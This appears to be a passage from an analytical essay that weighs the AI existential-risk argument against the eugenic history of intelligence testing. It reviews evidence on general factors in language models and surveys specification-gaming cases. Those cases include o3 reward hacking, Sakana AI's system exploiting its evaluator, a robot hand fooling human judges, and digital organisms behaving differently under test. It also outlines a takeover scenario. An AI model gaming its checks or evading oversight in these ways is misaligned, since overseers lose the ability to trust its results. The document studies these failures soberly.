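Aristotle argued that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature and better off with a master. Over the next two thousand years Europeans mostly justified power on other grounds, such as noble birth or the will of God, but they returned to Aristotle's argument to defend colonial conquest. The word "intelligence" was uncommon in English until the late nineteenth century, when it spread together with eugenics. Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wanted to find children who needed extra help at school. American psychologists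 who supported eugenics adapted his test to rank everybody. One of them, Lewis Terman, predicted in 1916 that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". Another, Carl Brigham, used wartime tests of 1.75 million army recruits to place "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. Brigham later admitted this analysis was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter immigration laws.

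Cave suspects that this history still affects how people think about AI. People in a culture that has long held that the cleverest are born to rule will naturally expect a cleverer machine to enslave them. The researcher Kate Crawford noticed that the people warning most loudly of superintelligence are affluent white men. Cave suggests this is because such men have long justified their position by claiming superior intelligence, so they have the most to lose if something more intelligent appears.

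This is plausible but untested, since Cave doesn't compare how worried different groups are. It also fits the AI risk argument imperfectly. Aristotle and the colonial powers claimed that superior minds had a right to rule, whereas proponents of the AI risk argument say that a machine could take control without any such right, and that this would be a disaster. Cave writes that the history "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise". He takes no side on the science of general intelligence and doesn't want people to stop using the word "intelligence".

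Cave's history does raise the question of why intelligence should bring power, and AI risk advocates need to answer it. The people with the highest IQs do not run the world. Cave quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, who points out that intelligence tests leave out leadership, charisma and "social adroitness". Someone trying to take power would badly need these, so a machine could beat everyone at the tests without being much of a threat.

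### From "The Bell Curve" to definitions of AI

Some links between this tradition and AI research are in print. In autumn 1994, critics were attacking Herrnstein and Murray's *The Bell Curve* for relying on outdated ideas about intelligence. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson believed that many of them were misinforming the public. She responded with *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement of 25 conclusions that she considered well established, which the Wall Street Journal printed with the signatures of 52 academics.

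Gottfredson had invited 131 people to sign. Of the 100 who replied in time, 48 declined, though only seven said the statement did not represent the mainstream. The signatories included Arthur Jensen, as well as Richard Lynn and J. Philippe Rushton, two of the best-known defenders of the view that racial differences in intelligence are innate. They also included David Lykken and Paul Meehl, whose questionnaire study Clayton uses against the eugenicists' significance tests.

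Gottfredson's statement defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. AI researchers have quoted this definition more than once, but have relied on it to different degrees. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) cites the statement as evidence that psychologists broadly agree about what intelligence is and how to measure it. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter then derive their own definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", from ten others, including Binet's. They quote Gottfredson's only afterwards, to show that the two are compatible, and could have written theirs without reading the statement. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) also treats Gottfredson's definition as a sign of expert agreement, then criticises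 it for merely listing examples and replaces it with another.

Microsoft's *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), an early study of the language model GPT-4, relied on the statement more heavily. The web developer Bjarnason (2023), in *Linda Gottfredson*, pointed out that the paper was built on Gottfredson's definition of intelligence. The researchers got a convenient list of abilities to look for from the definition, but by using it they lent credibility to a document that prominent defenders of race science had signed. A reader can still reject the statement's claims about race while agreeing that reasoning and planning are part of intelligence. The paper was in any case about what GPT-4 could do, and did not argue that AI would escape human control.

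Yudkowsky and Bostrom have both drawn intelligence as a line on which a mouse and a chimpanzee come well before any human, the village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side, and a superintelligence could be far beyond them. This does put all minds on a single scale, but the differences between people, which were the ones eugenicists cared about, are tiny on it.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) borrows more directly from psychometrics. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. The paper defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult across ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. These abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of mental testing. Two of the three people it is named after, Raymond Cattell and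 John Carroll, signed Gottfredson's statement. The paper also cites Jensen for a comparison between intelligence and an engine's horsepower.

Hendrycks and colleagues mainly use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to measure ten abilities separately. Each ability counts for 10 per cent of a total score, and in 2025 the language model GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead, because a system that scores 90 per cent might still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the score for each ability. However, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains, the theory also places one general ability above all the others.

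### What a general factor is

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explained this pattern. In the simplest version, a person's score x on a test is

x = λg + e

Here g is the person's general ability, e is everything particular to that test, including luck, and λ, the loading, is how strongly the test depends on g. If scores and g are on a standard scale, and the e's are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzle tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Vocabulary and arithmetic should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variation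 that g accounts for, which here is 64, 49 and 36 per cent, or about half on average.

Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. It can show that one common cause would explain the correlations, but other causes might explain them equally well. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed that many separate abilities could produce the same pattern. Suppose that people have 100 small abilities that vary independently, and that each test draws on a random selection of them: 64 for vocabulary, 49 for arithmetic and 36 for puzzles. Vocabulary and arithmetic will have 31.36 abilities in common on average (64 per cent of 49). If every ability counts equally, the correlation is the number in common divided by the square root of 64 × 49, which gives 0.56. The other two correlations are 0.48 and 0.42. These are exactly the figures that g would produce,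 although the example includes no general ability.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, raise the same objection about AI. Some researchers have assumed that g causes human performance and then looked for an equivalent in machines. If they find a general factor, its cause will be just as uncertain as it is in people. A more modest option is to treat g as shorthand for the correlation among scores.

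### General factors in language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 language models on 27 tasks. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.56, but the results suggested three factors rather than one: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, which would be odd if a single ability lay behind both. The statistical fit was poor because there were so few models, so the exact number of factors is very uncertain.

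Larger samples give more support to a single factor. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and one general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. But their original model, with four narrower abilities under the general one, failed, and they adjusted it several times to reach the final version. The tests were also rather alike, since nine of the twelve drew their questions from the same collection and none covered spatial ability.

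*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks. It also reports almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge that was not among the five. The size of a general factor depends on which tests researchers include.

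A strong general factor may also reflect how companies build models more than it reflects intelligence. Larger models do better at almost everything, so any mixture of small and large ones will show a general factor. Similarly, pupils from well-funded schools may do better at both French and chemistry without having one ability that serves for both. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factor often stands in for model size. When Kearns used a statistical model that treated size separately, it fitted the scores better and the dominant factor disappeared. Size is probably only part of the explanation, because in Ilić and Gignac's data the number of adjustable values in a model accounted for under a third of the variation in general ability.

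Benchmark scores tend to rise together, and the research group Epoch AI uses this tendency to track progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same line and adjusts them to match the published scores as closely as possible. Tests that several generations of models have taken connect old models to new ones, even after the older tests have become too easy to be useful. Because the method assumes a single line, the fact that it produces one is not evidence of a single ability. A price index has the same limitation but is still useful for following inflation, even though bread and rent may become more expensive for unrelated reasons. Epoch AI also cautions in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that comparing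 models released years apart raises the correlations, because such models differ on almost any task.

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, so it is compatible with a model having very uneven abilities compared with people. Each new model could improve on the last at everything and still be superb at mathematics but worse than a child at remembering yesterday's conversation. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's description of "savant" systems, which far exceed people at some tasks and fall far short of them at others. It rejects the common picture of AI moving along one line from narrow skills to human-level intelligence to superintelligence.

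### What the argument takes from hereditarianism

Hereditarianism combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. Gottfredson's statement deals with them under separate points.

| Claim | What the 1994 statement says | Does the AI risk argument use it? |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability underlies performance on different mental tests | Different tests all measure the same intelligence | Only some versions do, and they apply it to machines |
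| People differ in this ability largely because of their genes | Heritability is between 0.4 and 0.8 | No |
| Average differences between racial groups are innate | There is no definitive answer, but genes "could be involved" | No |

The second and third claims are about human heredity, so they don't apply to AI systems, which have no genes. The one exception in this literature is Bostrom's discussion, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, of selecting embryos to produce far cleverer people. That proposal needs the second claim, but his case about machines does not depend on the proposal.

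The argument for AI existential risk often doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. Eugenicists needed one because they wanted to decide which people should have children. If one person is good at languages and another at repairing engines, ranking them requires reducing both abilities to one number. Comparing people with a machine doesn't require such a number if the machine is better at everything that matters.

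Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence makes the difference easy to see:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is agent π's expected reward in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler environments count for more. Suppose there were only two environments, puzzles and bargaining. Agent A scores 0.9 on puzzles and 0.1 on bargaining, while agent B scores 0.5 on both. If puzzles have a weight of 0.7 and bargaining 0.3, A wins by 0.66 to 0.5. With the weights reversed, A loses by 0.34 to 0.5. But an agent that scored 0.95 on both would beat A and B whatever the weights.

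Critics of the formula focus on those weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to simplicity behind them. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists the formula among definitions that wrongly present a choice of values as purely technical. These are good objections to ranking A against B, but they do not affect the comparison with an agent that does better everywhere. AI risk advocates usually define superintelligence in that way, as a system that greatly exceeds people in nearly all domains. As *Unsocial Intelligence* notes, Bostrom denies that such a system needs "general" intelligence and leaves open how its abilities would fit together.

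Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, so a more intelligent system is by definition better at getting its way. This links intelligence to power, but only by changing what "intelligence" means. Benchmarks mostly measure something narrower. An advocate who argues from rising benchmark scores to a machine that could outmanoeuvre everybody still has to show that the scores predict success in the world.

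### The argument with specific abilities

The AI risk argument can avoid this ambiguity by naming the abilities it needs:

1. People build AI systems that are better than any human at AI research, hacking, persuasion and long-term planning.
2. Training does not reliably give these systems the goals their makers intend.
3. A system with the wrong goals can work out that people might stop it, and has reason to prevent this.
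4. It uses its abilities to do so, for instance by copying itself to other computers or talking people into helping it, and people fail to correct the problem in time.
5. The result is human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

The second and third steps hardly change, because neither includes a claim about how abilities are related. Researchers can also test for the abilities in the first step one at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "Cyberwarfare AI", which can attack critical infrastructure, "Pandemic AI", which can engineer dangerous new pathogens, and "Recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI development without people. They think such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

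Under the restated argument, the abilities no longer have to arrive together. Suppose AI has a 50 per cent chance of surpassing the best humans at each of the four abilities in the first step by some date. If the abilities always rise together, the chance of all four by then is also 50 per cent, but if they are independent it is only about 6 per cent. The correlations between benchmark scores suggest something in between. Companies will keep working on whatever is missing, so unevenness may only delay the danger. The delay could still matter a great deal, because people could learn from a system that is excellent at hacking but bad at planning before they had to deal with one that was good at both.

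Swoboda and colleagues doubted that people could stop a superintelligence partly because of how they defined one. Without that definition, this easy reply to sceptics is lost too, and whether people could stop an AI depends on the weaknesses of actual systems. A system that could not store new memories, like GPT-5 in 2025, might lose track of a plan that took months. But developers partly compensate by letting models process very large amounts of text at once, so nobody should count on such a weakness lasting.

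It also matters whom the AI has to beat. Bostrom's idea of intelligence covers companies, countries and humanity as a whole, as well as individuals. A program that hacks better than any single person may still be worse at it than a national security agency with thousands of staff. The AI could also be several specialised programs working together, with a combination of abilities that none has alone, though they would need compatible goals.

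Advocates also worry that a superintelligence would find a method nobody has thought of, which a list of known abilities cannot cover. They can reasonably say that a much better planner would surprise people. But they have to estimate how large and how frequent the surprises would be, and a picture that puts Einstein next to the village idiot on a scale of intelligence doesn't help with that.

### What happens to the intelligence explosion

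The single scale matters most to claims about how suddenly AI could improve. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad, the philosopher who has studied race science in these communities, examines the modern form of I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines. According to that hypothesis, self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Saying that AI will be a hundred times more intelligent than a person makes sense only if intelligence can be measured on a scale with units.

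A ranking isn't enough for this purpose. A quantity that doubles every year rises by the same amount each year on a logarithmic scale, so the same progress can look explosive or steady depending on the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* presents its method as a way to detect rapid acceleration, such as automated AI research might cause. A sudden bend in Epoch's index would be worth investigating, but whether it amounted to an explosion would depend on whether ten points near the top represented the same gain as ten points lower down.

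Thorstad's main objection is that the growth the hypothesis requires is implausible. Researchers find the easier ideas first, so later ones take more work. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress can also stall when one necessary input, such as chips or time for experiments, grows more slowly than the rest. If returns diminish so that a first improvement of 10 units makes possible a second of 5, a third of 2.5 and so on, the total never exceeds 20 units. If each improvement made a larger one possible, there would be no such limit.

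This is a strong reason not to take an explosion for granted, but it doesn't rule one out. Thorstad's evidence comes from decades in which people did the research. Companies could run far more AI researchers than there are human ones, which might make up for the growing difficulty of research until the companies ran short of chips.

An explosion confined to AI research would not need a general scale of intelligence. Researchers could measure how long it takes to halve the computing power required for a given result, and see whether that time keeps getting shorter. The resulting system might not be brilliant at persuasion or running factories. It would have to acquire those skills or build other systems that had them, and some skills may take practice with real people or equipment, which is harder to speed up than a computer experiment. If Kearns is right about size, better designs might not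 bring the broad gains that larger models have.

The most dramatic forecasts, in which a machine goes from human level to surpassing everyone at everything within days or weeks, depend on something like a single scale, or at least on abilities that rise together. This supports the mixed position, although the scale these forecasts need applies to machines and involves no claim about heredity. Thorstad's objections don't rule out a slower route, in which companies build superhuman AI hackers, planners and researchers one after another over several years and then connect them.

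## Specification gaming found by researchers with no stake in AI risk

The second of the five steps in the AI risk argument, that training does not reliably give AI systems the intended goals, is probably the easiest to test. Part of the evidence is specification gaming, or scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. AI safety researchers collect examples and cite them in support of their warnings, so a critic might suspect them of finding what they were looking for. That suspicion doesn't apply to people who ran into specification gaming while studying something else and mostly regarded it as a nuisance. So it matters whether a case came from someone with a stake in the answer, meaning someone who works on AI safety or campaigns about it.

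### How a score comes apart from its purpose

Specification gaming usually happens in this way:

1. A designer wants something that is hard to measure, such as a robot that walks well.
2. The designer picks a measurable stand-in, called a proxy, such as average speed over ten seconds.
3. A computer tries many variations, scores each one and keeps those with the highest scores.
4. Some variations score well by walking. Others score well in a way the designer never thought of, such as falling over quickly.
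5. The computer compares only the scores, so falling over wins if it scores higher or is easier to find.

None of this requires the system to understand what the designer wanted, let alone to defy it.

People respond similarly to badly chosen rewards. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a well-known 1975 management article, describes an American insurance company that gave its claims staff annual raises of 5 per cent for outstanding work, 4 per cent for ordinary work and 3 per cent for gross negligence. Anyone who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise. According to Kerr, the company hoped for performance but got attendance. It also judged accuracy by counting complaints. New staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" because customers complained when they were underpaid but usually kept quiet when they were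 overpaid.

Kerr blames managers' preference for simple numbers and easily observed behaviour, but also hypocrisy, because some employers may be getting exactly what they want while claiming to want something else. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, defended some of these reward systems, arguing that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals. It can therefore be hard to tell whether an employee has gamed a reward or done what the employer wanted. Cases involving machines are usually clearer, because the researchers wrote the scoring rule themselves and had no use for the behaviour it produced.

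### Evolved creatures and circuits

In 1994 Karl Sims tried to breed virtual creatures that could move across the ground. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which copies the best-scoring candidates with small random changes over many generations. Each creature's score was its average speed during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped the creatures would evolve clever limbs or snake-like motion, but he got tall, rigid towers that toppled over, some somersaulting to travel further. To stop this, he had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

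*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 such accounts from the researchers involved. In the examples below, the researchers had set a clear objective and then noticed something odd about the results.

| What the researchers rewarded | What evolved | How they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping, measured by how high the creature's lowest block rose | A tall pole with a heavy top, which fell over and swung its foot into the air | Scores improved almost tenfold, so they watched the creatures |
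| Programs whose output matched files of correct answers | A program that deleted the files, after which every program got a perfect score | Many perfect scores appeared at once, from programs that still didn't work |
| Stopping an aircraft with little mechanical stress | A force so large that the simulator's number overflowed and became zero | Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately |
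| Winning at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | A move so far away that opposing programs ran out of memory and crashed | They looked into why the player won so often |
| Eating food and avoiding poison, which was meant to require learning | A network that alternated between eating and not eating, because the items always alternated | The best networks had almost no connections |

Lehman and colleagues mention AI safety in their discussion, so they knew how others might use the collection. But the cases came from people studying evolution, robots or software repair, and several date from the 1990s, before Yudkowsky co-founded his institute.

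The collection can't show how often specification gaming happens, because its organisers asked for surprising stories and then chose a "greatest hits" from 90 submissions. Published papers, on the other hand, tend to understate how often it happens, because researchers normally report only the final, successful experiment and leave out the failures they had to fix. Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

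Similar surprises occurred with physical equipment. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only on that chip and at that laboratory's temperature. When Thompson disabled parts that weren't connected to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse. This wasn't strictly specification gaming, since the circuit did its job, but it depended on conditions that Thompson hadn't meant to be part of the solution.

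In a clearer case, Bird and Layzell tried in 2002 to evolve a circuit that oscillated steadily at 25,000 cycles a second. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the winning circuit scored almost perfectly, yet an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit had become a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers that happened to look stable during the two milliseconds in which the researchers sampled the output.

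The case closest to AI safety concerns comes from Charles Ofria, who was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant in a separate environment and eliminated it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. When he made the test inputs match the normal ones, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking each family line and eliminating any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

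### The bicycle that went in circles

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to choose the actions that bring more of it. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used this method to teach a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and reach a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They soon saw that their reward function had encouraged this.

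A simplified example in Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, shows why. Suppose each step costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To help the agent learn, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back now earn

(3 − 1) + (−1) = 1 point

An agent that keeps doing this will eventually collect more than 100 points, so it is better off never arriving.

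The slides explain a remedy published by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. Give every position s a value Φ(s), called its potential, and pay a bonus equal to the change in potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next position and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. If γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step back loses 3 points in addition to the usual 1. Going forward and back now earns (3 − 1) + (−3 − 1) = −2 points. The bonuses cancel out around any closed loop, so adding them doesn't change which behaviour is best. They can't repair an original reward that was wrong, however.

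Stories like this one also change in the retelling. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the bicycle as circling the goal, when it circled the starting point. The mistake doesn't affect the lesson, but it is a good reason to prefer first-hand accounts.

### Hidden data and hospital labels

CycleGAN, a method for training two neural networks together to translate images, gave a stranger result. For instance, one network turns aerial photographs into maps, and the other turns the maps back into photographs. The maps have to look like real maps, and the final photograph has to match the original. The designers hoped this would teach the networks what buildings and roads look like in each kind of image.

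In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. They noticed that the reconstructed photographs contained details that the maps didn't appear to show. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof came back perfectly, although that part of the map was plain grey. When they increased the map's contrast, they found a faint pattern in areas that had looked empty. The network that made the map had stored details of the photograph there, and the network that reconstructed the photograph had learned to recover them.

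Chu and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise to the maps. A change of about 3 levels out of 256, too small for a person to see, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as possible, as did saving the map as an ordinary compressed image. They weren't very surprised that the network hid data. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so a map without hidden data could not contain enough information to recover the original. The designers had in effect asked for something impossible, and hiding data was a way to satisfy the formula. The paper's main concern is that attackers could exploit the weakness to make the network produce any image they liked, and it does not discuss AI risk.

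Doctors found a more worrying case in chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana. The researchers measured a model's accuracy as the chance that it would rate a random X-ray with pneumonia as more suspicious than a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

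A model trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ignored the X-ray and rated Mount Sinai patients as more likely to have pneumonia scored 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images. A network could also recognise which hospital an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time, partly from details such as the labels marking left and right.

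Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia model relied on recognising the hospital by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When one had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the model did better on images from those hospitals but not on those from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the model was using the hospital as a clue, although the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the researchers could not rule out other differences between hospitals.

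This case follows the first three steps listed earlier, although many researchers would call it a shortcut and keep "specification gaming" for systems that choose actions. The doctors wanted a model that recognised diseased lungs, but training rewarded correct answers on a particular set of images. The model would have looked excellent in an ordinary test on new patients from the same hospitals.

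### Cases from people with a stake

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Jack Clark described the best-known example at OpenAI in 2016. Their agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Google DeepMind (2020) used the same case to explain how badly chosen intermediate rewards can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

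In a second example, from safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, people watched short videos of a robot hand and chose the one in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. This case shows that replacing a formula with a person's judgment doesn't remove the problem.

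Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, keeps a master list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which she intended as a resource for AI safety. She also co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*, so someone with a stake in AI risk helped produce this newer collection too. But Dharna and colleagues mostly left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and 16 of their 26 accounts were new ones from the scientists involved.

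Several of those scientists were building benchmarks for game-playing agents. In one set of *StarCraft II* battles, agents earned points for damaging enemy shields, which grow back over time. The agents learned to let the shields recover so they could damage them again. In another experiment, the scores rose steadily and the researchers thought training was going well. When they looked at the games, they saw that the agents were leaving the area the experiment controlled, and the game's own fairly competent program then took over and fought for them. In a 2021 competition in the dungeon game *NetHack*, many high-scoring agents stayed near the entrance killing monsters and made no serious attempt to finish the game.

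Nearly every feature of the boat race also appears in the bicycle experiment from 18 years earlier. A critic could exclude every case from a safety team and still have plenty of evidence that systems exploit badly chosen scores. Only the robot hand would be hard to replace, because none of the older cases shows a system misleading a human judge in that way.

### Why selecting harder can make it worse

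The mathematics behind this begins with Galton. He noticed that the children of unusually tall parents were also tall, but on average less so, and called this regression. Suppose a score U consists of what the designer wants, V, plus an error e:

U = V + e

Suppose also that V and e are independent, average zero and follow normal distributions with the same variance. The expected value of V for a given score is then

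U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e)) = U / 2

If a designer picks a candidate that scores 4, its expected V is 2. The other half of the score is, on average, error, because candidates whose errors raise their scores are more likely to be picked. This is disappointing, but a higher score still means a higher expected V.

The result changes if the error has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. The last column below uses a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom for the error, rescaled to keep the same variance.

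| Score U | Expected V with normal error | Expected V with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

V almost never reaches 10, but a heavy-tailed error occasionally does. A candidate that scores 10 therefore almost certainly did so because of error, and one that scores 100 is worth no more, on average, than a candidate picked at random. Among Sims's creatures, a very high speed was a sign that a tall tower was falling over.

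*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied this idea to the training of language models. Companies often train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. To limit the effect of errors in this reward, they add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors have light tails, relaxing the penalty can lead to models that are as useful as one likes. If the errors have heavy tails, some models can earn an enormous reward while being no more useful than the original. The title refers to Goodhart's law, usually summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". "Catastrophic" here means that the training achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster.

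Two of the three authors worked at organisations with a stake, Anthropic and FAR AI, but anyone can check their proof. They also measured the errors of actual reward models and found that these looked light-tailed, which does not support alarm. They warn that future sources of reward might be different, since heavy tails are common elsewhere.

A more general result concerns whether any imperfect proxy can be safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. This turns out to be very hard to achieve. Suppose a robot has three options:

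| Option | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 10 |

The proxy ranks A, B and C in the right order. But a robot that chooses A half the time and C half the time averages 5 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it switches to B, its proxy reward rises from 5 to 9 while its true reward falls from 5 to 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system can mix its options in any proportions, a proxy that ranks behaviour differently from the true reward in any way is hackable unless one of the two gives everything the same reward.

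This proves that gaming is possible under almost any realistic proxy. It doesn't show how likely a system is to find the harmful change or how much harm that change would do. The robot in the example would do best on both measures by always choosing C, and a system that searched thoroughly enough would end up doing that.

### Language models since 2025

One of the clearest recent cases came from a company that had strong reasons to avoid it. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write faster code for graphics chips, and claimed that some programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. Outsiders tried the code, and one found that a supposedly much faster program was slower. Sakana AI then admitted that its system had found a way to cheat by exploiting a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in some cases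 let it avoid the check for correct answers. The company apologised and said it would revise its claims.

Sakana AI's system used evolutionary search, as did the program that deleted the files of correct answers, but combined it with language models far more capable than anything available when that happened. The researchers had again left a gap in the scoring, and the system exploited it. This time people outside the company discovered the problem, only after the announcement.

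The best-known figures on how often models cheat come from people with a stake in AI risk. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that it had found reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7 per cent) at a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that on the research tasks the model could read the code that calculated its score. A single rate of cheating would therefore mean very little without a description of the task, and o3 is now an old model.

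METR also asked o3 whether the behaviour was what the user would have wanted, and it consistently answered that it was not. The bicycle agent could not understand what its designers wanted, but o3 could describe the user's wishes correctly and still produce the hack. Understanding an instruction is evidently not enough to make a system follow it, contrary to the argument people sometimes make that specification gaming will disappear once AI systems are clever enough.

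By August 2026, Dharna and colleagues had concluded that large models trained on internet data had not solved specification gaming and could make it worse. They based this judgment on selected cases, not on a trend in measured rates. Developers have also become more alert to the problem, and a company that catches a loophole before release has little reason to publish it.

### From a gamed score to a catastrophe

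Researchers with no interest in AI risk have found specification gaming for decades, in both simple and far more capable systems, as one would expect if the argument's second step can be separated from the movement behind it. But that step is about goals, and getting a high score in the wrong way does not show that a system has a goal. The X-ray model only sorted images. The boat-racing agent had learned what to do in one game, and there is no reason to think it would have looked for targets anywhere else.

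The cases give even less support to the third step, that a system with the wrong goals resists correction. In most of them the researchers changed the scoring rule or repaired the simulator, and the system had no means of stopping them. Ofria's organisms came closest to resisting, since they behaved differently under test and his first two attempts to control them failed. But this behavior came from selection alone, without any organism working out that somebody might intervene. The example is a good reason to be careful with safety tests, because a system can pass a test for the wrong reasons without planning anything. It is much weaker evidence that a system would foresee being switched off and prevent it.

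People also corrected almost all of these failures, but this evidence is biased towards reassurance because a collection of anecdotes can't include failures that nobody noticed. Zech and colleagues discovered the problem with the X-ray model because they had images from a third hospital system, and they warned that doctors who trusted such a model too much could harm patients. Gebru wants people to attend to this sort of present harm. But the older cases complicate her and Torres's call for narrow systems that engineers can test, because nearly all involved a system that was built for one defined task and did very well on its test.

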